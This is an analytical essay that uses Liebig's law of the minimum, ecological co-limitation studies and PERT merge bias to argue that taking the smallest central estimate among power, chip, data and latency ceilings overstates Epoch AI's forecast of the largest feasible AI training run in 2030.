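In *Reconciling the von Liebig and Differentiable Crop Production Functions* (1988, published in a journal in 1990), Berck and Helfand worked out what happens when every plant obeys a minimum rule but conditions vary across a field.

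In a hypothetical field, five plots have enough water for 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tonnes of grain respectively. The farmer spreads fertilizer evenly, and each plot yields the smaller of the amounts its water and fertilizer allow. The next table compares this field with one where every plot has enough water for 6 tonnes.

| Fertilizer on each plot, in tonnes of grain it allows | Average yield, uneven water | Average yield, even water |
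|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6 |

The even field's response has a sharp corner at 6 tonnes. On the uneven field, successive steps in fertilizer add 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 tonnes, as one plot after another runs short of water. An economist who saw only the averages could fit them exactly with the quadratic 1.1n − 0.05n², where n is the amount of fertilizer, even though no plot has a quadratic response.

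Berck and Helfand derive the general rule. Let F(n) be the share of the field with too little water to use fertilizer n. With both inputs measured in tonnes of grain, as above, the slope of the average yield is

1 − F(n)

This is the share of the field where fertilizer is still the scarcer input. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how water varies across the field. If every amount of water between two limits is equally common, the curve is quadratic. An exponential distribution, in which larger amounts are increasingly rare, gives a Mitscherlich-type curve. A Pareto distribution, which has a longer tail of very wet plots, gives a Cobb–Douglas function.

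Water can also substitute for fertilizer across the field as a whole, though not on any single plot. With 6 tonnes of fertilizer, the average yield is 4.8 tonnes. If the farmer uses 10 percent less fertilizer, giving every plot 30 percent more water brings the average back to 4.8 tonnes. The extra water raises yields on the two driest plots, which makes up for the loss on the others, where fertilizer was scarce.

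When water is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the elasticity of substitution for the whole field works out as

σ = (1 − r)/(2 − r)

where r is the fertilizer applied, as a share of what the wettest plot could use. The elasticity is close to 0.5 when fertilizer is very scarce, 0.33 when r is one half, and zero when every plot has enough. On each plot it is zero throughout.

At 6 tonnes of fertilizer, the uneven field yields 20 percent less than the even one, although both have the same total water. Berck and Helfand prove that making the water more uneven without changing the average can never raise the yield.

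Which formula is more useful depends on what the farmer knows about the soil. Berck and Helfand cite a 1976 study by Richard Perrin, who compared the profits from fertilizer advice based on each function. The von Liebig function did slightly better with detailed soil information, but the quadratic did much better with only average soil characteristics.

### Houthakker's firms

Houthakker's 1955 result also starts from units that use inputs in fixed proportions, and it helps explain how a national economy can adjust more easily than a factory. But the mechanism is different, because his firms can shut down.

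Suppose two firms each make a product that sells for $10. One needs three hours of labor and one unit of fuel to make it, and the other needs one hour and three units. If an hour of labor and a unit of fuel each cost $2, both firms spend $8 and stay open. If labor rises to $3, the first firm's cost rises to $11 and it closes, while the second firm's cost rises to $9 and it stays open. The industry used equal amounts of labor and fuel before the change and now uses three times as much fuel as labor, although neither firm changed its method.

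When an industry has many firms, a small price change closes only a few of them, so the industry moves smoothly from one mix to another. Houthakker found that if the firms' input needs follow a Pareto distribution, the industry has exactly a Cobb–Douglas production function. According to Berck and Helfand, David Levhari later found the distribution that produces a CES function.

Berck and Helfand's plots, by contrast, all stay in production, and many have water or fertilizer they cannot use. Their smooth curve comes from inputs that are not moved to the plots that need them, while the earlier one comes from choosing which units to run.

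### When the plateau moves

Conditions vary between years as well as between plots, and farmers usually have to buy fertilizer before they know the weather. *Linear Response Stochastic Plateau Functions* (Tembo, Brorsen and Epplin, 2003; an early version of a 2008 article) models the variation between years with a plateau that rises in good years and falls in bad ones. It uses data from 28 years of wheat trials in Oklahoma, with between zero and 100 pounds of nitrogen per acre.

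With a fixed plateau, the best amount of nitrogen is all or nothing. Tembo and colleagues estimated it at 64 pounds per acre for any nitrogen price up to 70 cents a pound, with wheat at $3 a bushel. With a random plateau, the farmer should keep adding nitrogen until

probability that nitrogen is the limit = r/(p × b)

where r is the price of nitrogen, p the price of wheat, and b the extra wheat from a pound of nitrogen when nitrogen is scarce. This is Berck and Helfand's rule for the slope, with years in place of plots.

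At 10 cents a pound, nitrogen costs about a ninth of the value of the wheat it can add, so another pound is worth applying if the crop has more than an 11 percent chance of needing it. The table shows the best amounts of nitrogen at three prices.

| Price of nitrogen per pound | Fixed plateau | Random plateau | Profit lost per acre by assuming a fixed plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 64 pounds | 67 pounds | $0.02 |
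| $0.10 | 64 pounds | 59 pounds | $0.25 |
| $0.60 | 64 pounds | 47 pounds | $6.37 |

With nitrogen at 10 cents, the best rate is lower under the random-plateau model than under the fixed-plateau model, even though extra nitrogen is good insurance when it is cheap. This is because each pound of nitrogen adds more wheat in the random-plateau estimates, so the crop reaches the average plateau with 50 pounds instead of 64. The data strongly favored the random-plateau model, but at ordinary prices the choice of model hardly affected profits.

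A wrong model can be more expensive for other crops. Tumusiime, Brorsen and colleagues studied 14 years of rye and ryegrass grown for cattle in *Determining Optimal Levels of Nitrogen Fertilizer Using Random Parameter Models* (2011). When they let the slope of the response vary from year to year as well as the plateau, the recommended nitrogen fell from 182 to 144 pounds per acre. Using the fixed version would cost a farmer about $9 an acre. A Mitscherlich curve with random parameters fit the data nearly as well, but gave a recommendation of only 107 pounds.

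AI developers also have to order some inputs before they know how much of the others they will get. Nitrogen is cheap compared with wheat, so it makes sense to have some to spare. Power is likewise cheap compared with chips, so a developer who can secure extra power in advance should prefer spare power to spare chips.

### From fields to training runs

The five plots could also be five data centers, each owned by a different company, with chips in place of fertilizer and power in place of water. If each has 6 units of chips, and their power supplies can run 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, together they can run 24 units. A forecaster who took the smaller of total chips and total power would get 30, 25 percent too high.

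A smooth function is therefore a sensible choice for forecasting the computing capacity of a country or the world, even if chips and power are used in fixed proportions in every data center. But this kind of smoothing lowers the total below the smallest overall ceiling, so it doesn't support the CES estimates that put the largest training run above that ceiling.

It is also a poor guide to the largest run at a single site. In the example, that run would use 6 units, and the sites with the most power could run more if they had more chips. The next table shows the effect of giving every site 10 percent more of one input.

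| Change at every site | Total computing | Largest single-site run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more chips | +5% | +10% |
| 10% more power | +2.5% | No change |

Chips and power both seem to matter in the national total, but only chips matter for the largest run. A forecaster who estimated an elasticity from national data and applied it to one run would therefore wrongly conclude that extra power could make up for missing chips.

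A company that owned all five sites could restore the sharp corner in the total by moving chips from sites with too little power to sites with spare power, so that all 30 units could run. Farmers can't easily move rain between plots in the same way. If the company also connected the sites well enough to train one model across them, the limit on the run would again be the smaller of total chips and total power.

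Grimm and colleagues suggested a way to combine fixed proportions with economic choice, though they had no data to test it. In their proposal, labor and capital can replace each other in getting water or nitrogen to the crop, but water and nitrogen still can't replace each other. The equivalent for a training run would be

run = min[power(grid, generators, batteries), chips(factories, equipment)]

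Gas turbines could then stand in for a grid connection, but extra chips could not.

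## What ecology found about limitation by several resources

Crop trials involve one species on a prepared field. Ecologists have run similar experiments on wild grassland, streams, lakes and seawater, where many species grow together and adjust to whatever is scarce. AI developers can adjust too, so these experiments are a better test of the minimum rule when the proportions of resources aren't fixed.

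### Reading four plots

A factorial experiment tries every combination of the nutrients being tested. The simplest has four treatments: nothing added, nitrogen only, phosphorus only, and both. The table shows hypothetical growth for four possible outcomes, with the untreated plot set at 100.

| Outcome | Nitrogen only | Phosphorus only | Both | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single limitation | 150 | 100 | 150 | 0 |
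| Serial limitation | 150 | 100 | 220 | 70 |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Independent co-limitation | 150 | 150 | 200 | 0 |

Synergy is the gain from adding both nutrients minus the sum of the gains from adding each alone. In serial limitation, phosphorus helps only once the plants have enough nitrogen. In simultaneous co-limitation, neither nutrient helps alone, while in independent co-limitation each does, with or without synergy. Many ecologists call any result with positive synergy "synergistic co-limitation", which includes serial limitation even though only one nutrient is scarce at a time.

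The law of the minimum can produce the first three outcomes but not the fourth. The third requires a plot that starts with the two nutrients in exactly the proportions the plants need. In a CES function with σ above zero, adding either nutrient alone always helps at least a little.

### A thousand fertilizer experiments

Elser, Bracken and colleagues (2007), in *Global analysis of nitrogen and phosphorus limitation of primary producers*, combined 1,069 experiments on land, in fresh water and in the sea. Adding nitrogen and phosphorus together produced strong synergy in all three environments.

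An average like this can hide large differences between individual experiments. Harpole, Ngai and colleagues (2011), in *Nutrient co-limitation of primary producer communities*, therefore sorted the 641 experiments that included all four treatments. They counted a response only if growth was above or below the untreated level by a factor of at least 1.385.

| Response | Experiments | Share |
|---|---|---|
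| Serial limitation | 141 | 22% |
| No response | 131 | 20% |
| Simultaneous co-limitation | 114 | 18% |
| Single limitation | 95 | 15% |
| Some negative response | 95 | 15% |
| Independent co-limitation | 65 | 10% |

Single and serial limitation, the outcomes that Liebig's law normally predicts, make up 37 percent of cases. Strict co-limitation, either simultaneous or independent, makes up 28 percent. Harpole and colleagues conclude that the law has some practical use but fails in at least a quarter of cases.

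These shares depend on the 38.5 percent threshold. As the threshold rose from 5 percent to over 200 percent, the share with strict co-limitation fell from about 40 to 25 percent. Independent co-limitation became less common, while simultaneous co-limitation or no response became more common.

For example, in a CES function with σ = 0.2 and equal weights, doubling either nutrient alone raises growth by 17 percent, and doubling both raises it by 100 percent. An ecologist would call this simultaneous co-limitation under the 38.5 percent threshold but independent co-limitation under a 10 percent threshold. With fixed proportions (σ = 0), doubling either nutrient alone would not raise growth, and doubling both would still raise it by 100 percent, so only fairly precise measurements can distinguish a σ of 0.2 from a σ of zero.

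Simultaneous co-limitation occurred in 18 percent of the experiments. It should be rare if Liebig's law fully explained limitation, because it would then require an almost exact balance between the two nutrients. It was no more common where the surroundings had a balanced ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus, at least in the 115 experiments that reported both. That comparison is weak, because the reported totals include forms of the nutrients that plants can't use.

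The older experiments also differed in their doses and methods. For *Grassland productivity is limited by multiple nutrients*, Fay, Prober and colleagues (2015) used the same doses and methods at 42 grasslands on five continents for three to five years. They added nitrogen, phosphorus, and potassium with micronutrients, in all eight combinations. Nitrogen alone raised growth by 18 percent on average and phosphorus alone by 9 percent, but the two together raised it by 40 percent. They found that nutrients limited growth at 31 of the sites, and that some pair of nutrients was co-limiting at 29.

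Researchers who test more nutrients tend to find more limits. *Anaemic Streams* (2026) reports that, among 40 streams, nitrogen limited or helped to limit algal growth in 30, iron in 21, phosphorus in 20 and zinc in 13. A study of only nitrogen and phosphorus would have missed iron and zinc. Forecasters who consider only power, chips, data and latency could also miss a limit, and under the minimum rule, omitting one can make their estimate too high but not too low.

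### Finding the scarcest nutrient in seawater

*Global analysis of ocean phytoplankton nutrient limitation reveals high prevalence of co-limitation* (Browning and Moore, 2023) compiles 159 assessments of what limits phytoplankton, the drifting algae and bacteria at the base of the marine food web. Nitrogen was the first limit in 39 percent of the assessments, iron in 32 percent, and both together in 9 percent. Co-limitation or serial limitation appeared in 43 percent, which may be an underestimate because many experiments added only one nutrient.

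Adding more kinds of nutrient led to faster phytoplankton growth. The average net growth rate was 0.03 a day with nothing added, 0.20 with one nutrient, 0.42 with two and 0.73 with three. Part of this trend arose because researchers tested more combinations in warm water, where phytoplankton grow faster anyway.

Browning and Moore also tried to predict the limiting nutrient from the seawater alone. They divided the concentration of each nutrient by the amount that phytoplankton typically need and picked the smallest result, as a minimum-of-ceilings estimate does. In about 140 experiments, this method picked the right nutrient 74 percent of the time and the wrong one only once. In another 16 percent, it picked one of two co-limiting nutrients. In most of the remaining experiments, no added nutrient helped.

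The method was much worse at predicting the size of the response. The ratio of nitrogen to iron in the water explained only 20 percent of the variation in growth after nitrogen was added, and 24 percent after iron was added. A minimum-of-ceilings estimate may likewise identify the scarcest input more reliably than it predicts how much a developer would gain from more of it.

### Roots and leaves

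Roots take up nitrogen and leaves capture light, so a plant short of one resource can grow more of the part that supplies it and less of the other. In 1985 the ecologists Arnold Bloom, Stuart Chapin and Harold Mooney used ideas from economics to work out the best division of growth between them. A plant with more nitrogen than it can use has grown too many roots and would do better with more leaves. A plant grows fastest when every resource limits it equally, so that all of them have a positive shadow price.

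A small model shows how this changes the minimum rule. Let a be the daily growth that nitrogen would support if the plant consisted only of roots, b the growth that light would support if it consisted only of leaves, and r the share of roots. Then

growth = min[a × r, b × (1 − r)]

This is greatest when the two terms are equal, at r = b/(a + b), which gives

growth = 1/(1/a + 1/b)

The result is a CES function with σ = 0.5, even though the plant uses nitrogen and light in fixed proportions. With a = 30 grams and b = 60 grams, the best plant is two-thirds roots and grows 20 grams a day. The table shows what happens when its supplies double.

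| Change | Growth before the plant adjusts | Growth after it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Twice the nitrogen | 20 | 30 |
| Twice the light | 20 | 24 |
| Twice as much of both | 40 | 40 |

A short experiment on this plant would show simultaneous co-limitation, and a long one would show independent co-limitation. Harpole and colleagues also found independent co-limitation more often in longer experiments, though they suggest this was due to changes in the mix of species and in other resources.

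Gleeson and Tilman (1992), in *Plant allocation and the multiple limitation hypothesis*, accepted that optimal plants should be short of every resource at once, but argued that experiments are unlikely to show strong responses to all of them. One reason is that the response to a resource depends on how much of itself the plant must devote to obtaining it. In the model above, 1 percent more nitrogen raises growth by r percent, where r is the fraction of the plant that is roots. If a plant were 95 percent roots, 10 percent more light would add only about 0.5 percent to its growth. Few field experiments could detect that, so researchers would usually conclude that nitrogen was the only limit.

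Real plants don't follow the theory exactly either. Farrior, Tilman and colleagues watered and fertilized 36 plots of prairie plants in Minnesota for four years and reported the results in *Resource limitation in a competitive context determines complex plant responses* (2013). The plants responded to both water and nitrogen, which contradicts the idea of a single limiting resource. But where nitrogen was low, extra water made them grow more fine roots, whereas optimal allocation predicts fewer.

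Farrior and colleagues explain this by changes in which resource is limiting. Soil can go from wet in the morning to too dry by midday, much faster than a plant can grow or shed roots. At any moment one resource limits growth, but over a season several do. Watering shortens the dry periods, so plants are short of nitrogen for more of the season and benefit more from roots that collect it.

### From one species to many

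A community could adjust even if no individual plant could, because its mix of species can change. Suppose a gram of one species needs two units of nitrogen and one of phosphorus, and a gram of another needs one of nitrogen and two of phosphorus. With 12 units of nitrogen and 9 of phosphorus, the first species alone would reach 6 grams, and the second alone would reach 4.5. A mixture of 5 grams of the first and 2 grams of the second uses up both nutrients and weighs 7 grams.

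Three more units of either nitrogen or phosphorus would allow 8 grams, with more of the first species if nitrogen is added and more of the second if phosphorus is. The two nutrients are perfect substitutes for the community's total weight, although σ is zero for each species. They are substitutes only while the ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus is between one half and two. Outside that range, one species takes over and a single nutrient limits it.

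In *Does Liebig's law of the minimum scale up from species to communities?*, Danger, Daufresne and colleagues (2008) used a model and laboratory cultures of bacteria to show that competition can produce such a mixture. The communities' overall needs tended to match the supply, so that several resources limited them at once and total biomass was as large as possible. How closely needs matched supply depended on the diversity of species available.

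Mixing species doesn't explain every departure from Liebig's law. Spijkerman, de Castro and Gaedke (2011), in *Independent Colimitation for Carbon Dioxide and Inorganic Phosphorus*, grew a single species of alga with little carbon dioxide and phosphorus. The law of the minimum fit their measurements less well than a model in which both resources independently limited growth.

### When the minimum is close enough

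Tang and Riley (2021), in *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, derived the law from the chemistry of growth. They treated an organism as one large enzyme that must pick up a molecule of each of two nutrients before it can make anything. Let a and b be the two supplies, each measured so that a supply of 1 allows half the maximum growth when the other nutrient is plentiful. Growth, as a share of the maximum, is then approximately

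1 / [1 + 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b)]

The terms 1/a and 1/b represent the time spent waiting for each nutrient. The last term is a correction, because the enzyme can wait for both at once. The law of the minimum follows from assuming in turn that each nutrient is unlimited, and taking the lower result:

min[a/(1 + a), b/(1 + b)]

The next table compares the two formulas when a is 1.

| Supply of b | Minimum rule | More accurate formula | Overestimate |
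|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.498 | 0.5% |

The minimum is therefore a good approximation when one resource is much scarcer than the other, but not when they are about equally scarce. If both supplies are equal and very small, the overestimate approaches 50 percent.

Tang and Riley fitted both formulas to two sets of measurements on algae and six on marsh plants. The minimum rule fit the algae data about as well as the other formula did, but it fit the plant data poorly. Its parameter estimates could be wrong even where it fit well. For one group of algae, its estimates of maximum growth and nutrient needs were four to six times those from the more accurate formula.

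Training runs can involve similar waiting. If the chips spend one second of each step calculating and one second exchanging results, the step takes two seconds when one follows the other and one second when they overlap completely. The minimum rule assumes complete overlap. Epoch AI's central ceilings for power and chips differ by a factor of 4.5. With a gap that large, the minimum would be at most 4 percent too high under Tang and Riley's formula. The error would be larger if a developer had brought the two ceilings close together.

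### Where developers differ from plants

Before placing any orders, a developer with a fixed budget is in much the same position as the plant. With the chip and power ceilings from the earlier $200 billion example in place of a and b, the formula for roots and leaves gives the same 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So σ = 0.5 can describe a developer's purchases even if chips and power never replace each other, but the resulting run is smaller than either ceiling.

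The comparison with plants is weaker once a developer has placed its orders. A plant can adjust its roots within a growing season, while a developer may wait years for power, which then arrives a whole campus at a time. Suppose a developer's chips grow steadily over a year from 1 gigawatt's worth to 2, while its power supply stays at 1 gigawatt until a second campus opens in December. Chips and power match at the end of the year, but power is the only limit for almost all of it, and extra chips in June would add no usable compute. A forecast for a particular month may therefore have to use the smallest ceiling, even if developers balance their inputs well in the long run.

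Developers can change the ratio of their inputs more freely than plants can. Phytoplankton need about 16 atoms of nitrogen for each atom of phosphorus, and individual species can vary that ratio only somewhat. From Chinchilla to Beam, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters rose fiftyfold in four years. This change is more like one species replacing another than a plant growing extra roots, but a developer can choose any ratio in between for a single run.

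That freedom mostly concerns data and compute, and does little to relieve a shortage of power relative to chips. For example, using less precise numbers gets more operations out of each chip and each watt, so it raises the chip and power ceilings together without easing the shortage of one relative to the other.

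## How to combine ceilings that are uncertain

When a training run needs its inputs in fixed proportions, the size of the largest feasible run equals the smallest ceiling. Because the ceilings are uncertain, taking the smallest of their central estimates usually overestimates that size, even if each estimate is sound.

### Why the minimum comes out low

Suppose power and chips each limit a run to either 1 × 10²⁹ or 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with equal probability. Each ceiling then averages 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The table shows the average of the lower ceiling and the average of the higher ceiling, in units of 10²⁹ FLOP.

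| How the ceilings are related | Average of the smaller | Average of the larger |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Always both high or both low | 2 | 2 |
| Always one high and one low | 1 | 3 |

If they are independent, both are high only a quarter of the time, so the smaller is usually 1. The general rule for ceilings X₁ to Xₙ, with E meaning the average over all outcomes, is

E[min(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≤ min(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

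In every outcome, the smallest ceiling is at or below the power ceiling, so the average smallest ceiling can't exceed the average power ceiling. The same is true of chips and every other input.

The median of the minimum also can't exceed the smallest of the ceilings' medians, because a run of a given size is no more likely to fit under all the ceilings than under any one of them.

The median of the minimum can be far below the lowest of the individual medians. If four ceilings are independent and have the same distribution, the minimum exceeds a given value only when all four do. When each has an 84 percent chance of exceeding it, the chance that all four do is 0.84⁴, or about 50 percent. The median of the minimum is therefore at about the 16th percentile of each ceiling's distribution. With two ceilings, it is at about the 29th.

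### Epoch AI's four ceilings

To apply this to Epoch AI's forecast for 2030, we can fit a lognormal distribution to each of its four 80 percent intervals. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| Input | Fitted median, in FLOP | Chance of allowing 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 50% |
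| Chips | 7.1 × 10²⁹ | 80% |
| Data | 3.5 × 10³⁰ | 82% |
| Latency | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 99.9% |

If the ceilings are independent, multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives a 32 percent chance that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is feasible. The median of the minimum is about 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP, half the headline figure.

The next table shows how the result changes when the logarithms of all four ceilings are correlated. In the last column, all four are always at the same percentile.

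| | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median largest run, in FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| Chance of 2 × 10²⁹ | 32% | 43% | 50% |
| Power is the smallest | 59% | 68% | 98% |
| Chips are the smallest | 23% | 19% | 0% |
| Data is the smallest | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| Latency is the smallest | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |

Correlation raises the median because a developer with a high power ceiling is then more likely to have high ceilings for chips and data too. Only perfect correlation brings the median back to 2 × 10²⁹. With these four distributions, the chance of a 2 × 10²⁹ run is between 11 and 50 percent however the ceilings are related.

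Epoch AI's median for chips is 9 × 10²⁹, and its central figures for power, 8 gigawatts for six months, give 2.4 × 10²⁹. Using these as the medians raises the chance under independence only slightly, from 32 to 37 percent.

Averages would be much more misleading than medians here. The fitted power ceiling has an average of 1.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP, five times its median, because a few very high outcomes pull the average up. Taking the smallest of the four averages would give an estimate ten times the median of the minimum.

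Epoch AI's simulation combines whole distributions within the power estimate, but the report doesn't state whether the overall figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is the median of simulated minima across all four inputs or the smallest of the four medians. The second seems more likely, because the fitted median for power alone is 2 × 10²⁹. Six more years of fourfold annual growth would also produce this figure, so it may just be the trend, which Epoch AI then judged the ceilings to permit.

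The chance that an input sets the lowest ceiling also measures the value of having more of it. If the ceilings are independent, a 1 percent increase in the power ceiling raises the typical run (the geometric mean) by 0.59 percent, and a 1 percent increase in the chip ceiling raises it by 0.23 percent. In Tembo and colleagues' rule for wheat, the value of extra nitrogen likewise depends on the probability that nitrogen is the limit. A developer who must order chips before knowing the power supply therefore gains something, on average, from extra chips, even if chips and power can't replace each other.

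### Merge bias in project schedules

Project managers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1950s, except that theirs involves a maximum instead of a minimum. A building can open only when its slowest chain of tasks is finished. PERT, a planning method from that decade, replaced each task's uncertain duration with its average and used the length of the longest resulting chain as the project's expected duration. This estimate is probably too short, because another chain might turn out longer.

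The statistician Charles Clark worked out the size of the error for two chains. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the larger of two quantities that follow bell curves and may be correlated. If their averages are μ₁ and μ₂, their standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and their correlation r, the average of the larger is

μ₁Φ(k) + μ₂Φ(−k) + a × φ(k)

where a² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r × s₁s₂ and k = (μ₁ − μ₂)/a. Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of a point. The last term is always positive, and it shrinks as the correlation rises.

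Van Slyke (1963) simulated such projects thousands of times in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*. In one set of examples, two chains ran in parallel, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the first had an average of 10.

| Average length of the second chain | Average length of the project |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10.00 |
| 8 | 10.04 |
| 9.5 | 10.35 |
| 10 | 10.56 |

PERT would give 10 in every case, but with ten equal chains the average rose to 11.65. The error is negligible when one of two chains is much longer than the other, which is also why latency hardly affects the estimate for training runs.

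Clark's formula also works for a minimum, with the two weights swapped and the last term subtracted. Applying it to the logarithms of the power and chip ceilings alone gives a typical run of 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the two are independent and 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP if their correlation is 0.5.

Schedulers call the effect merge bias because it arises where chains of tasks meet. Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, gives an example with three identical chains, each about 45 percent likely to finish by 21 September, the date PERT predicted for the project. The whole project had only about a 10 percent chance of finishing by then.

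Real projects can have far more than three chains. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a Coast Guard ship project in which 57 tasks led directly into one delivery milestone. The project's managers had listed a single risk. Even if the tasks were independent and each had a 99 percent chance of finishing on time, the milestone would have only a 56 percent chance of being met on time.

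The bias is sometimes small. In a standard example that Van Slyke reworked, PERT gave an average duration of 66 and the simulation gave 67. But *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which the manager's chances of finishing on time looked very good and were in fact very poor. The bias is large when several chains have similar averages and large uncertainties. Epoch AI's power and chip ceilings fit this description fairly well, since their medians differ by a factor of 3.5 and each interval spans a factor of 50 or more.

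Van Slyke also proposed a "criticality index", the probability that a task is on the longest chain. The equivalent here is the probability that an input has the smallest ceiling. In one example, the task with the highest index was not on the chain that PERT identified as the longest. A forecaster who looks only at the smallest central estimate could similarly overlook the input most likely to limit the training run.

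Joint optimization does not avoid the problem. Van Slyke notes that for linear programs, where the goal and the limits are all weighted sums, solving the problem with the average of uncertain supplies always gives an answer at least as high as the true average. This is because averaging the best plans for each possible set of supplies gives a plan that is feasible with average supplies, so the best plan for average supplies must do at least as well. The result needn't hold when output grows faster than an input, as it does for data at 20 tokens per parameter.

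### Shared causes

Ceilings can be correlated because the same uncertain quantity affects several of them. For example, the power and chip ceilings both depend on the length of the run and the developer's share of national capacity.

These two shared quantities correlate the ceilings only weakly. Epoch AI gives ranges of 2 to 9 months for the length of the run and 16 to 40 percent for the share. If a simulation draws each quantity once, uses it in both ceilings, and draws everything else independently, the correlation between the logarithms of the two ceilings is about 0.17. Most of the uncertainty comes from other sources, such as how fast the power supply and chip production grow.

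Epoch AI gives those two growth rates a correlation of 0.5. If everything else behind the two ceilings were correlated to that extent, the overall correlation would be just under 0.6. With data and latency still independent, the chance of a 2 × 10²⁹ run would then be 38 percent and the median about 1.2 × 10²⁹. This set of correlations is probably closer to the relationships Epoch AI describes than a correlation of 0.5 between all four ceilings, because building more power plants does little to increase the supply of text.

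Forecasters often underestimate shared causes. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, examined two groups of completed projects, comparing the estimated and actual time for each task. In a group of five, the total time for three projects fell in the most extreme 1 percent at one end or the other of what independent errors would allow. Whole projects ran fast or slow together. In their own model, every task in a project is multiplied by the same random factor:

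actual time = B × X

where B is common to the project and X is particular to the task. An equivalent for training runs would be a factor for investment that raises or lowers several ceilings at once. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* names investor sentiment as something that could break current trends, and a loss of confidence would slow orders for chips and generators alike.

Forecasters, including Epoch AI, often use a Gaussian copula to simulate correlations between uncertain quantities. A copula is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint distribution without changing any of them. The forecaster draws a set of correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each number to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile from the corresponding quantity's own distribution.

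This method handles rare disasters poorly. With a correlation of 0.5, if power is in the worst 1 percent of its range, chips have only about a 13 percent chance of being in the worst 1 percent of theirs. That is far too low if the same event would cause both. In *37*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024), Epoch AI director Jaime Sevilla said that Nvidia designs roughly 90 percent of AI chips and TSMC in Taiwan makes a similar share. A war or blockade there would reduce the number of chips and force developers to keep older, less efficient ones, so the same electricity would support a smaller run.

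It is better to explicitly model an event that would lower several ceilings at once. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crisis that cuts the power and chip ceilings tenfold, and that the original intervals don't allow for it. The chance of a 2 × 10²⁹ run then falls from 32 to 29 percent. The drop is small because most of the outcomes the crisis affects would have fallen short anyway. However, the crisis makes very small runs much more likely.

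### Deliberate adjustment

Ceilings can also be related because developers respond to shortages, for example by training for longer. Epoch AI represents this with correlations, which describe how often two values occur together but don't model the developer's decision.

Suppose a developer will have either 4 or 8 gigawatts, with equal probability, and the run can last either three or six months. The table uses the chip efficiency Epoch AI expects for 2030.

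| How the simulation sets the length | Run with 4 GW, in FLOP | Run with 8 GW, in FLOP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.6 or 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 or 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.35 × 10²⁹ |
| Perfect negative correlation with power | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Longest length allowed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |

A negative correlation between power and training time rules out the smallest runs, as a real adjustment would, but it also rules out the largest. The result might be a good forecast of what a developer with a fixed target would choose, but it is a poor estimate of what is feasible, because a developer with plenty of power could still train for six months.

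If a developer with a fixed budget buys more generators, less money is left for chips, so the power ceiling rises and the chip ceiling falls. But a larger budget can raise both ceilings, so uncertainty about its size makes them move in the same direction. A single correlation between the ceilings would mix these two effects and might come out near zero, even though neither effect is small. A simulation can separate them by drawing a budget first and then choosing the best way to divide it.

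### The better of several routes

Having several ways to get the same input helps the developer. The average of the highest ceiling among the routes is at least as high as the average for any one route, for the same reason that the average minimum is low. In the example with two values, the larger of two independent routes averages 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with 2 × 10²⁹ for either alone. With four independent and equally good routes, the median for the best route equals the 84th percentile for any one of them.

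Power is the clearest example of how having two options can raise the median ceiling. Epoch AI's intervals for a single campus and for several sites imply medians of about 5 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If the two ceilings were independent, the higher of them would have a median of about 2.7 × 10²⁹, even though the single-campus ceiling is usually lower. The actual gain over 2 × 10²⁹ is smaller because both ceilings depend on how fast the country builds power supply.

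Another way to meet a constraint could offset much of the merge bias. Suppose a developer could instead power the whole run with on-site generators, and the largest run they could support had the same distribution as Epoch AI's power ceiling but was independent of it. The chance of enough power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would rise from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance that all four ceilings allow the run would rise from 32 to 49 percent.

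The developer gets this benefit only by waiting to see which route works or by paying to keep both open. A developer who must choose in 2027 between ordering turbines and waiting for a grid connection gets whatever that choice delivers. The simulation should then choose between the routes using only what the developer will know in 2027, not hindsight about which one delivered more.

### Missing limits and cautious inputs

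Leaving out a limit can only make the estimated minimum too high. If an omitted limit is independent of the others and has an 80 percent chance of allowing a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, including it would cut the overall chance of such a run from 32 to 26 percent. Including two such limits would cut it to 21 percent.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect data movement within and between chips to reduce utilization in runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP with 2024 technology. Epoch AI left this loss out, although it expected the imbalance between computation and memory access to matter more than latency on current hardware. A forecast for 2030 should include the loss, preferably by having utilization fall as the run gets larger.

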